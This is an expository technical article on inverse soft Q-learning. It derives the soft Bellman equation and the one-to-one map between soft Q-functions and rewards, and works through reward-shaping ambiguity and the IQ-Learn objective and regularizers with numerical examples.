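# Inverse soft Q-learning: inferring rewards and policies from a single Q-function

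## Imitation, reward inference and the reinforcement learning loop inside it

Inverse soft Q-learning is a family of methods for learning from demonstrations, which are records of the situations an expert met and the action the expert took in each. The expert might be a driver or a program that plays a game well. The methods estimate a single function, the soft Q-function, which assigns a number to every pair of situation and action. Short formulas then convert that function into a policy, which is a rule for acting as the expert does, and a reward, which is a score under which the expert's choices make sense. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gave the approach its name. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older way to infer a reward, is slow because it trains a policy afresh each time it revises the reward estimate.

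### Demonstrations and cloning

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), which depends only on s and a. The first state comes from a start distribution p₀. A discount γ between 0 and 1 weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, which gives a rough horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about 100 when γ is 0.99. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward. In imitation, the learner sees the expert's states and actions but no rewards.

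Offline methods work from a fixed dataset of demonstrations. Online methods also act in the environment and observe where their own actions lead, still without any reward. (Part of the literature reserves "online" for methods that can question the expert during training, which is a much stronger form of access.)

Behavioral cloning is the simplest offline method. It fits π by supervised learning, with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, typically by maximizing the sum of log π(a|s) over the data. But the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next, so a mistake can lead it to states the demonstrations don't cover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the loss at each step is at most 1, a policy that errs with probability ε on the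 expert's states can incur up to T²ε extra loss over T steps. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can err, and the other from the number of later steps an error can affect. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Some problems reach this bound. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert to label the states it visits and retrains on the enlarged dataset, so an expert must be available during training.

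How much this matters is less settled than the textbook account suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss. They found that for a deterministic expert and a policy that shares its parameters across time steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed range, it need not grow at all. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. The theoretical result assumes that the class of policies contains the expert, and for stochastic experts the quadratic growth can return.

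Continuous actions are a harder case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the horizon, than its error on the expert's data, even though the environment damps disturbances. The two findings are compatible, since the second is a worst case and the walking robot evidently is not one. But the lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from expert data alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, and its proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Inferring a reward therefore does not by itself prevent compounding errors. The learner also needs information about what its actions do, a richer kind of policy (such as one that commits to several actions at a time), or demonstrations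 that cover a wide enough range of situations.

### Soft values and soft-optimal policies

Most work on reward inference assumes an expert who chooses well but with some randomness. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning models this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the learner maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over actions is the entropy of the policy in state s, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action there and largest if it picks uniformly. The bonus can be multiplied by a weight, which is 1 here.

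The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted expectation of everything that follows, entropy bonuses included:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], where V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

V is the soft value of the state under π. To find the best policy, hold Q fixed and look at one state. The task is to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximize V(s) and sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0 for every action, with η the multiplier on the sum, so π(a|s) must be proportional to exp Q(s,a). Normalizing, and substituting back, yields

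π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

This is the soft-optimal policy. Suppose a state offers two actions with Q-values 1 and 0. The policy takes the better one about 73% of the time, and the soft value is log(e + 1), or about 1.31: the average Q-value of 0.73 plus an entropy of 0.58. Putting the new expression for V into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation,

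Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')].

For a given reward, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If two Q-functions differ by at most Δ anywhere, their log-sum-exp values also differ by at most Δ, so applying the right-hand side to both leaves them at most γΔ apart. Repeating this from any starting guess therefore converges to the solution, with each sweep multiplying the maximum error by at most γ. Convergence can be slow. At γ = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 sweeps over all states and actions to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in error.

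Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that for a standard distribution of shocks the two models predict identical behavior, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

### Where the loop comes from

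Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that explains the expert's behavior, but too many rewards do. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in the ordinary sense, including the expert's. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that many informative rewards also share an optimal policy. Methods therefore need a further criterion to choose among these rewards.

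The criterion behind inverse soft Q-learning compares how often the learner and the expert do each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted distribution of the state-action pairs it visits:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

One can picture running the policy and, after each visit, stopping with probability 1 − γ; ρ is the distribution of the pair at which the run stops. The average reward E_ρ[r] is then 1 − γ times the expected discounted total. Write ρ for the learner's occupancy measure, ρ_E for the expert's and H(π) = E_ρ[−log π(a|s)] for the policy's discounted entropy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning solves

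max over r, min over π of E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The outer problem is to find the reward under which the expert outperforms the learner by the largest margin. The inner problem is to find the learner's best policy for that reward. The reward regularizer ψ is a convex penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit or overfitting a small dataset.

The reinforcement learning loop comes from the inner minimization over π. For a fixed r, this means maximizing E_ρ[r] + H(π), which is a complete entropy-regularized reinforcement learning problem. It must be solved before the resulting ρ can be used to update r. Leaving the penalty aside, the update raises the reward of state-action pairs that the expert visits more than the learner and lowers the rest. The new reward then defines a new inner problem. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, interpret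 the classical algorithms as dual ascent, a standard optimization procedure in which r(s,a) weights the mismatch between the two occupancy measures at that pair. Dual ascent works well when re-solving the inner problem after each update takes little computation, but here it requires a run of reinforcement learning each time.

The amount of computation is still a problem. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the alternation between reward and policy as a major bottleneck and a source of instability. One way to reduce the computation is to improve the policy by a single step per reward update instead of training it to convergence. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead differentiates through the inner solution, but this requires approximating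 a large matrix of second derivatives.

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), became the standard one. It trains a discriminator, a classifier D(s,a) that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. Training alternates one gradient step on D with one reinforcement learning step in which the policy treats log D as its cost. On most of the simulated robots in their tests, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a humanoid it matched the expert while cloning never passed 60%. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as many environment samples as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Two networks trained against each other are hard to tune, and Garg and colleagues cite sensitivity to small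 implementation details as one reason to look for another method. GAIL also doesn't recover a reward that explains the expert's behavior, because once the learner matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere. Its theoretical advantage over cloning is limited too. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), an earlier analysis that improved the dependence on the horizon from 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ) implicitly assumed known dynamics, and its error fell only as 1/√N in the number of demonstrations N, compared with 1/N for cloning.

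### The flow identity

Occupancy measures obey a conservation law. The weight on a state must equal the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that flows in from elsewhere:

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s̃,ã} P(s|s̃,ã) ρ(s̃,ã).

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies this, and any non-negative ρ that satisfies it belongs to exactly one policy, namely ρ(s,a) divided by Σ_a' ρ(s,a'). Searching over policies is therefore equivalent to searching over valid occupancy measures.

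A consequence of the law does much of the work in later derivations. For any bounded function V of the state,

E_ρ[V(s) − γV(s')] = (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where s₀ is a start state. To prove it, write the left side as a sum over time: (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t E[V(s_t) − γV(s_{t+1})]. The term for t = 0 is V(s₀) − γV(s₁), the next is γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂), and so on. Each negative part cancels the positive part of the following term. After T terms only V(s₀) − γ^T V(s_T) remains, and the last piece vanishes as T grows because V is bounded. A recording that breaks off after T steps does leave that piece behind, so real datasets satisfy the identity only approximately.

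The right side does not depend on the policy, so it is the same for the expert, the learner and any other policy that starts from p₀. An average over the learner's visits, which would ordinarily require running the learner, can therefore be replaced by an average over start states, some of which are already in the demonstrations.

### Divergences and conjugates

It remains to explain what the regularizer ψ does. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging a function of their ratio:

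D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) f(ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)), with f convex and f(1) = 0.

The ratio is awkward, because nobody can read it off a finite sample. The convex conjugate removes it. For a convex function f the conjugate is f⋆(y) = max over x of [xy − f(x)], and for well-behaved f the same operation applied twice returns f, so that f(x) = max over y of [xy − f⋆(y)]. Using this at every state-action pair, with a separate y = g(s,a) for each, gives

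D_f(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = max over g of E_ρ[g] − E_ρE[f⋆(g)],

which contains nothing but averages, and samples can estimate those.

Take the χ²-divergence, for which f(x) = (x − 1)². The maximum of xy − (x − 1)² lies at x = 1 + y/2, so f⋆(y) = y + y²/4. Substituting, and renaming −g as r, produces

χ²(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = max over r of E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] − ¼E_ρE[r²].

Apart from the entropy term, this is the inverse reinforcement learning objective with ψ(r) = ¼E_ρE[r²]. Penalizing the squared reward is equivalent to using a χ² distance between occupancy measures. The maximizing reward is r = 2(1 − ρ/ρ_E). Suppose there are only two state-action pairs, which the expert visits with weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the learner with 0.5 each. The rewards are then 0.75 and −3, with the large negative reward on the pair the learner overuses, and the divergence is 0.5625. If the learner visits a pair that the expert never does,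 the penalty does not cover that pair, so its reward can fall without limit and the divergence is infinite.

Other regularizers work the same way. The objective is convex in ρ and concave in r, so the max and the min can change places, and for a general ψ the problem becomes

min over π of ψ⋆(ρ_E − ρ) − H(π).

The choice of ψ thus determines which distance imitation minimizes. GAIL's choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Garg and colleagues also list the total variation distance for rewards within a fixed range and the Wasserstein-1 distance for smooth rewards. Without a regularizer, the learner must match the expert's occupancy exactly. Ho and Ermon reject this as useless in practice because most state-action pairs never appear in a finite dataset, and an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting any of them.

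None of this yet removes the inner loop, which is needed because the best policy cannot be read directly from r. Given Q, the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), with no further training, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. Garg and colleagues built IQ-Learn on this observation. It searches over Q instead of r, so each candidate determines both a reward and the optimal policy for that reward. One function may therefore be enough where GAIL trains two. The environment enters only through the expectation over next states in the formula for r.

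## The one-to-one map between soft Q-functions and rewards

The formula r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] leaves open which policy V belongs to. If the learner follows some policy π, perhaps one still in training, then V is the soft value V^π, the mean of Q − log π over that policy's actions, and the formula defines the inverse soft Bellman operator for π:

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')].

If the learner instead follows the soft-optimal policy for Q itself, V becomes a log-sum-exp and the formula defines the optimal operator:

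(T* Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[log Σ_a' exp Q(s',a')].

Each operator takes a table of Q-values and returns a table of rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that both operators are bijections, meaning every reward comes from exactly one Q-function. A search over Q-functions therefore covers every possible reward exactly once.

### Why the map has an inverse

For a fixed policy the proof is a matrix inversion. Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next, where the environment draws s' and π draws a'. With Q, r and log π as vectors that have one entry per pair, the definition of T^π reads

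r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π).

Subtracting log π from both sides gives r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π), and so

Q = log π + (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π).

The inverse exists because each row of P^π sums to 1. Multiplying a vector by γP^π therefore shrinks its largest entry to at most γ times its former size, and the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … converges to the inverse. Expanding the formula with this series yields Q = r + γP^π(r − log π) + γ²(P^π)²(r − log π) + …, which is the soft Q-function as first defined: the immediate reward, followed by discounted rewards and entropy bonuses. (Here π must give every action some probability, so that the logarithms are finite.)

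T* is also a bijection, but we can't show this by inverting a matrix because log-sum-exp is not linear. Instead, we can use the fact that T*Q = r is the soft Bellman equation rearranged, which has exactly one bounded solution for every reward by the contraction argument. That argument still needs a proof that log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs. Kang proves this by comparing the sums for two sets of inputs term by term. If corresponding inputs differ by at most Δ, each exponential in one sum is between e^(−Δ) and e^Δ times its counterpart in the other. The same bounds hold for the sums, so their logarithms differ by at most Δ.

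Both proofs fail at γ = 1. In an environment with one state and one action, every Q-function would imply a reward of Q − Q = 0. None would imply a reward of 1, since an endless stream of ones has no finite total. More generally, adding a constant c to every Q-value changes every implied reward by (1 − γ)c, which is zero when γ = 1. Tasks that are certain to end, with a value of zero at the end, are an exception.

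When γ is just below 1, the map is still exact, but the recovered reward is sensitive to errors in Q. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100, so the Q-values are about a hundred times as large as the rewards. A 1% error in Q can then be as large as the reward itself. An error common to all states mostly cancels in the subtraction, but one that varies from a state to its successor carries over into the reward. The policy depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so a learned Q-function can yield a good policy even when the reward recovered from it is poor.

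### Fixed-policy and optimal operators compared

T^π is affine in Q, so it maps the average of two Q-functions to the average of their rewards. T* is not affine. Suppose an action leads to a state with two actions, whose values are 1 and 0 under one Q-function and 0 and 1 under another. The log-sum-exp is 1.31 in both cases. Averaging the two functions makes both values 0.5, and the log-sum-exp drops to 1.19. The averaged Q-function therefore implies a reward for the earlier action that is 0.12γ higher than the average of the two rewards. Because T^π is affine, an objective that is concave in the reward is also concave in Q under T^π, but showing this under T* requires a further argument.

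The operators agree at the soft-optimal policy. There Q(s,a) − log π_Q(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, so averaging over actions changes nothing and T^(π_Q) Q = T*Q. For any other policy, the soft value is lower than the log-sum-exp by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π_Q, the average of log(π/π_Q) over the actions π takes. Hence

(T^π Q)(s,a) = (T* Q)(s,a) + γ E[KL(π(·|s') ‖ π_Q(·|s'))].

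The divergence is never negative, so computing the reward with a policy that differs from π_Q overstates the reward. With continuous actions, log-sum-exp becomes an integral that has no exact formula when Q is a neural network, so algorithms routinely train a separate policy to approximate π_Q and use T^π in place of T*. The identity gives the size of the error.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) uses the operator without its entropy term to learn from human comparisons of behavior, and proves that this version is also a bijection for a fixed policy. The paper also explains that a fixed policy is not enough for learning, because a Q-function can imply exactly the right rewards under π even when π acts badly. The method therefore keeps improving the policy during training, so that the operator approaches the one for the optimal policy.

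### Rewards from single transitions

The expectation over s' is a problem when the dynamics are unknown, because a dataset records one next state for each action taken. Garg and colleagues therefore compute a reward for each recorded transition,

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s').

In a deterministic environment, this equals r(s,a). In a stochastic environment, it varies with s' but averages to r(s,a) over next states, so it is an unbiased estimate.

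Squaring the single-transition reward estimate, Q(s, a) − γV(s'), gives a biased estimate of the squared reward. Suppose an action with Q = 5 leads with equal probability to a state of value 0 or a state of value 10, and γ is 0.9. The two estimates are 5 and −4, which average to the true reward of 0.5. Their squares average to 20.5, whereas the square of the true reward is 0.25. Kang shows that the excess is always γ² times the variance of V(s'), here 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. More data of the same kind does not reduce it. One way to remove it is to use two independent next states from the same state and action, but recorded demonstrations almost never contain them. The bias matters because the χ² regularizer penalizes the squared reward. When applied to single transitions, it also penalizes Q-functions whose values differ widely among the possible next states.

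### A two-state example

For example, an environment could have two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5. In state A the learner can stay, which leaves it in A, or go, which moves it to B. State B is absorbing, with a single action that keeps the learner there. Going earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0.

Nothing happens in B, so V(B) = 0 and Q(A,go) = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Staying earns nothing now and leads back to A, so Q(A,stay) = 0.5 V(A). The soft value of A must therefore satisfy

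V(A) = log(e + exp(V(A)/2)).

Substituting x = exp(V(A)/2) gives the quadratic x² = x + e, whose positive root is about 2.223, so V(A) ≈ 1.598 and Q(A,stay) ≈ 0.799. The soft-optimal policy assigns probability exp(1 − 1.598) ≈ 0.55 to going and 0.45 to staying.

A learner that maximized reward alone would go at once, since waiting only delays the single reward. The soft-optimal learner often waits because each extra step in A adds another entropy bonus. Expected discounted reward accounts for 0.71 of the 1.598, and entropy accounts for 0.89.

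To recover the rewards, apply T*:

- r(A,go) = 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1
- r(A,stay) = 0.799 − 0.5 × 1.598 = 0
- r(B) = 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0

Even in this example, the recovered reward depends on the choice of operator. Under a policy that always goes, the soft value of A is Q(A,go) = 1, because the policy has no entropy. T^π then gives staying a reward of 0.799 − 0.5 = 0.30. This is the correct reward for a learner that always goes and has these Q-values.

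Adding 2 to both Q-values at A makes them 3 and 2.799. The soft value of A also rises by 2, to 3.598, so the probabilities exp(Q − V) stay at 0.55 and 0.45. But the implied reward for going is now 3, and the reward for staying is 2.799 − 0.5 × 3.598 = 1. The two Q-functions have different rewards, as a bijection requires, even though they produce the same behavior.

### Many Q-functions for one policy

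The same thing happens in any environment. Add an arbitrary function of the state, f(s), to Q. Every exponential in the log-sum-exp gains a factor exp f(s), so V(s) also rises by f(s), and the policy exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) does not change. The implied reward changes by

f(s) − γ E[f(s')],

which is potential shaping. Shaping a reward and shifting its Q-function by a function of the state are thus the same operation.

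Adding a function of the state, f(s), is the only way to change Q without changing the policy. If two Q-functions have the same soft-optimal policy π, then Q₁ − V₁ and Q₂ − V₂ both equal log π, so Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. In the example, Q has three entries, but the policy has only one free number, the probability of going. The policy doesn't determine the other two numbers, f(A) and f(B). The following rewards all produce the same 55% chance of going.

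| Shift f(A) | Shift f(B) | Reward for going | Reward for staying | Reward per step in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One could describe these rewards as a reward for leaving, a larger reward for leaving plus a reward for staying, a penalty for waiting, and a reward for being in B. We cannot distinguish them using demonstrations from this environment, although they could make different behavior optimal if, say, "go" led somewhere else. Another natural choice is f = −V, which sets every soft value to zero and turns the implied reward into log π(a|s). This reward is −0.598 for going and −0.799 for staying.

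A reward regularizer selects one of these candidates, which may not be the original reward. With the policy fixed and the three state-action pairs weighted equally, minimizing the sum of absolute rewards selects the penalty for staying, whose total is 0.5, compared with 1 for the reward that generated the behavior. Minimizing the sum of squares instead assigns 1/6 to going, −1/3 to staying and 1/6 to each step in B. The reward an inverse method recovers therefore depends partly on the regularizer its designer chose.

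Shaping is older than the inverse methods. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied it as a way to speed up reinforcement learning with extra rewards. They proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make the learner's policy suboptimal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, came close to the Q-function view. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout training, so their Q-values always differ by a function of the state, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable.

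Those results concern ordinary optimality, where the policy shows which action is best but not by how much. More changes to the reward therefore leave the optimal policy of a particular task unchanged. Without entropy, the learner in the example would still go immediately if staying earned 0.4, and no shaping function produces that change alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a task. Soft-optimal behavior carries more information, because the log of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. In the example, log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.20, or 1 − 0.799. Soft-optimal behavior also fixes the scale of the reward. Doubling the reward for going raises the probability of going from 55% to 69%, whereas a learner without entropy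 would behave as before. If the expert's randomness is not soft-optimal, the probabilities still convert into Q-values, but those values no longer measure how much the expert prefers one action to another.

### Earlier inverse operators

The idea of inverting a Bellman equation to obtain a reward predates 2021. Economists had used part of the idea since 1993, when Hotz and Miller recovered differences between Q-values from observed choice probabilities, as Kang recounts. In machine learning, Garg and colleagues credit two earlier lines of work with a similar operator.

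Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, worked with a special class of problems. The controller chooses the distribution of the next state directly, and pays a cost q(x) for being in state x plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its chosen distribution and the passive dynamics p(x'|x), which describe what the system does if left alone. With v(x) as the optimal expected future cost, the controller moves to x' with probability proportional to p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')). Their algorithm, OptV, fits v to observed transitions by maximum likelihood, a convex problem, and then computes the cost from a formula. For tasks that end in a terminal state it is

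q(x) = v(x) + log Σ_x' p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')).

This has the same structure as T*, with costs in place of rewards and state values in place of Q-values. Dvijotham and Todorov describe OptV as the first inverse algorithm that never solves the forward problem of finding the best policy for a given cost. In a grid world, fitting the cost directly gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long, because it required solving the forward problem at each step. They supplied exact visit frequencies instead of sampled demonstrations, so the comparison is evidence about speed but not about learning from little data.

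In this class of problems the policy also determines the cost uniquely. The control cost is fixed in advance and only the state costs are unknown, so the cost cannot include shaping terms that depend on the action. Uniqueness holds only for such problems and requires knowing the passive dynamics. Ordinary decision processes fit the framework only approximately, with no guarantee on the quality of the result, though in the grid worlds the inferred policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on the largest.

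Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, came to the inverse operator from behavioral cloning. They trained a classifier that gives each action a score q(s,a), with the expert's action meant to score highest by a margin. They then read the score as an optimal Q-function and computed its reward from what they called the inverse Bellman equation:

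R_q(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[max_a' q(s',a')].

This is T* with an ordinary maximum in place of log-sum-exp. A penalty on the absolute value of R_q adds the dynamics to what would otherwise be pure classification. It assumes that the true reward is zero almost everywhere. The classification loss compares scores within a state, so adding f(s) to them leaves it unchanged, and only the penalty determines the shift. Their method also uses single transitions, and they point out that the average of the absolute estimates is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so the penalty is stricter than intended in random environments. The objective is not convex, and their training procedure is not guaranteed to find its global minimum.

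Piot and colleagues later built a general theory around the operator in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They defined imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning so that the inverse optimal Bellman operator is a bijection between their solutions. Rewards can still be ambiguous, because the operator acts on Q-functions and many Q-functions share a policy. Garg and colleagues extended the operator to entropy-regularized learning, where it gives the reward in the maximum-entropy objective. In 2014, Piot and colleagues had used it only as a penalty on a classifier.

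## Inverse soft Q-learning: objective, algorithm and results

Because every reward comes from exactly one Q-function, Garg and colleagues could replace the search over rewards with a search over Q-functions. They start from the maximum-entropy objective,

L(π,r) = E_ρE[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r),

which the reward r maximizes and the policy π minimizes. The change of variables removes both the average over the learner's visits and the inner minimization over π, although the online version of the algorithm still collects data from the learner.

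### Deriving the objective

Substituting r = T^π Q gives

J(π,Q) = E_ρE[T^π Q] − E_ρ[T^π Q] − H(π) − ψ(T^π Q).

The two middle terms still depend on the learner's occupancy measure ρ. Leaving out their minus signs, they add up to

E_ρ[T^π Q] + H(π) = E_ρ[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γV^π(s')].

The average of Q − log π over the policy's actions is V^π(s) by definition. The right side is therefore E_ρ[V^π(s) − γV^π(s')], which equals (1 − γ)E_p₀[V^π(s₀)] by the flow identity. This is what one would expect, since the soft value of a start state is the total reward and entropy that the learner collects from there. The objective becomes

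J(π,Q) = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s')] − (1 − γ)E_p₀[V^π(s₀)] − ψ(T^π Q).

Garg and colleagues use regularizers that average r − φ(r) over the expert's state-action pairs, where r is the reward and φ is a concave function. Subtracting this penalty from the expert's average reward leaves a single term, E_ρE[φ(r)]. With φ(r) = r there is no penalty. The χ² penalty has φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), which rises more and more slowly, peaks at r = 2α and then falls.

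The last step is to insert the best policy for a given Q. If φ never decreases, this is the soft-optimal policy π_Q, and V^π becomes V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). What remains is a function of Q alone, which IQ-Learn maximizes:

J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E_p₀[V(s₀)].

Both averages are over states in the demonstrations. The first term raises the Q-values of the expert's actions relative to the value of the states they lead to. The second lowers the value of the start states, and so lowers the Q-values of all actions there, including those the expert did not take.

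Setting the derivative of J* with respect to each Q(s,a) to zero shows what the solution looks like. Write w(s,a) for φ'(r(s,a))ρ_E(s,a), the expert's occupancy measure multiplied by the slope of φ. The condition is

w(s,a) = π_Q(a|s) [(1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s̃,ã} P(s|s̃,ã) w(s̃,ã)].

This is the conservation law for a learner that follows π_Q, so w must be the learner's occupancy measure ρ, which gives ρ = φ'(r)ρ_E. Without a penalty, the slope φ'(r) is 1 everywhere, so the learner matches the expert exactly. With the χ² penalty, the slope is 1 − r/(2α), so r = 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E).

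With a penalty, the entropy term makes the learner's policy differ from the expert's even with unlimited data. Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, and the expert takes the first 90% of the time. With α = 1, the learner minimizes the χ²-divergence minus its policy's entropy, and takes the first action 83% of the time. Lowering the weight on entropy from 1 to 0.01 brings this to 89.9%. Garg and colleagues used weights of about 0.01 in their control tasks and 0.0001 in Atari games, so their objective gave little reward for acting randomly.

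### Choosing the regularizer

Garg and colleagues concentrate on three regularizers.

| Condition on the reward | Regularizer ψ(r) | φ(x) | Distance minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded range | 0 if r stays between −R_max and R_max, infinite otherwise | x | 2R_max × total variation |
| Smoothness | 0 if r changes by at most K per unit of distance, infinite otherwise | x | K × Wasserstein-1 |
| Small squares | E_ρE[r²]/(4α) | x − x²/(4α) | α × χ² |

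The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times how far it moves. (The paper also writes the χ² penalty as αr², in which case the distance is χ²/(4α) and a larger α means a stronger penalty.)

The hard limits are difficult to impose because the reward exists only as a difference of Q-values. For total variation, Garg and colleagues limit the network's output instead. If every reward lies within ±R_max, then every Q-value lies within ±(R_max + log|A|)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. But Q-values within this bound can still imply rewards outside ±R_max. With R_max = 0.5, four actions and γ = 0.99, the permitted Q-values run from about −189 to 189, so the Q-values of neighboring states can differ by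 enough to imply a reward in the hundreds. For the Wasserstein distance, they penalize large gradients. They found total variation less effective than the other two, and the Wasserstein version harder to stabilize in complex environments, so their online results use χ².

Other choices of φ give the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and Kullback–Leibler divergences. On a simulated lunar lander, with one demonstration and ten random seeds, χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger did about equally well, and Kullback–Leibler did worse. Changing φ from the standard form, φ(x) = −exp(−(x + 1)), to φ(x) = −exp(−x) fixed the reverse Kullback–Leibler version. Both forms represent the same divergence, and their rewards differ only by a constant of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, that constant shifts every Q-value by 100 in a task that never ends, which may be hard for a network to learn if its outputs start near zero. Garg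 and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### When the objective is concave

For a fixed policy, J is concave in Q because T^π is affine. For a fixed Q, the best policy is the one that minimizes J, which is harder to find because changing the policy also changes the implied reward. Moving π away from π_Q lowers the soft value of the start states, which always increases J. It also raises the reward by γ times the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which increases J as long as φ is non-decreasing. Under that condition, π_Q is the best policy for every Q.

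The same condition makes J* concave. Log-sum-exp is convex, so the implied reward Q − γE[V(s')] is concave in Q, and a non-decreasing concave function of a concave function is concave. Garg and colleagues also prove that the change of variables preserves the saddle point, the pair of policy and reward where changing either one alone cannot improve its side of the objective. Because T^π and T* are bijections, the new problem has the same solution as the old one whichever variable is optimized first.

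The χ² penalty satisfies the condition only where the reward is at most 2α. Above that, φ decreases as the reward grows, and concavity can fail. In one example, α = 1, γ = 0.9 and an expert action with a Q-value of 5 leads to a state with two actions. Those two actions are worth 1 and 0 under one Q-function and 0 and 1 under another. Both Q-functions imply a reward of 3.82, where φ is 0.17. Averaging them lowers the log-sum-exp of the next state, which raises the reward to 3.93 and reduces φ to 0.07. A concave function cannot be lower at the average of two points than at both points, so concavity fails here.

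Garg and colleagues show that the unique saddle point still exists. For any policy, the best reward is 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), which cannot exceed 2α because the ratio is never negative. The solution therefore lies where φ is non-decreasing, but training can pass through Q-functions that imply larger rewards. For those Q-functions, a policy that follows the gradient of J can move away from π_Q. To avoid this, they move the policy toward π_Q at every step, regardless of the gradient of J, and state that this converges with enough steps. However, their analysis treats Q as a table with an independent entry for each state and action. An objective that is concave in those entries is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network.

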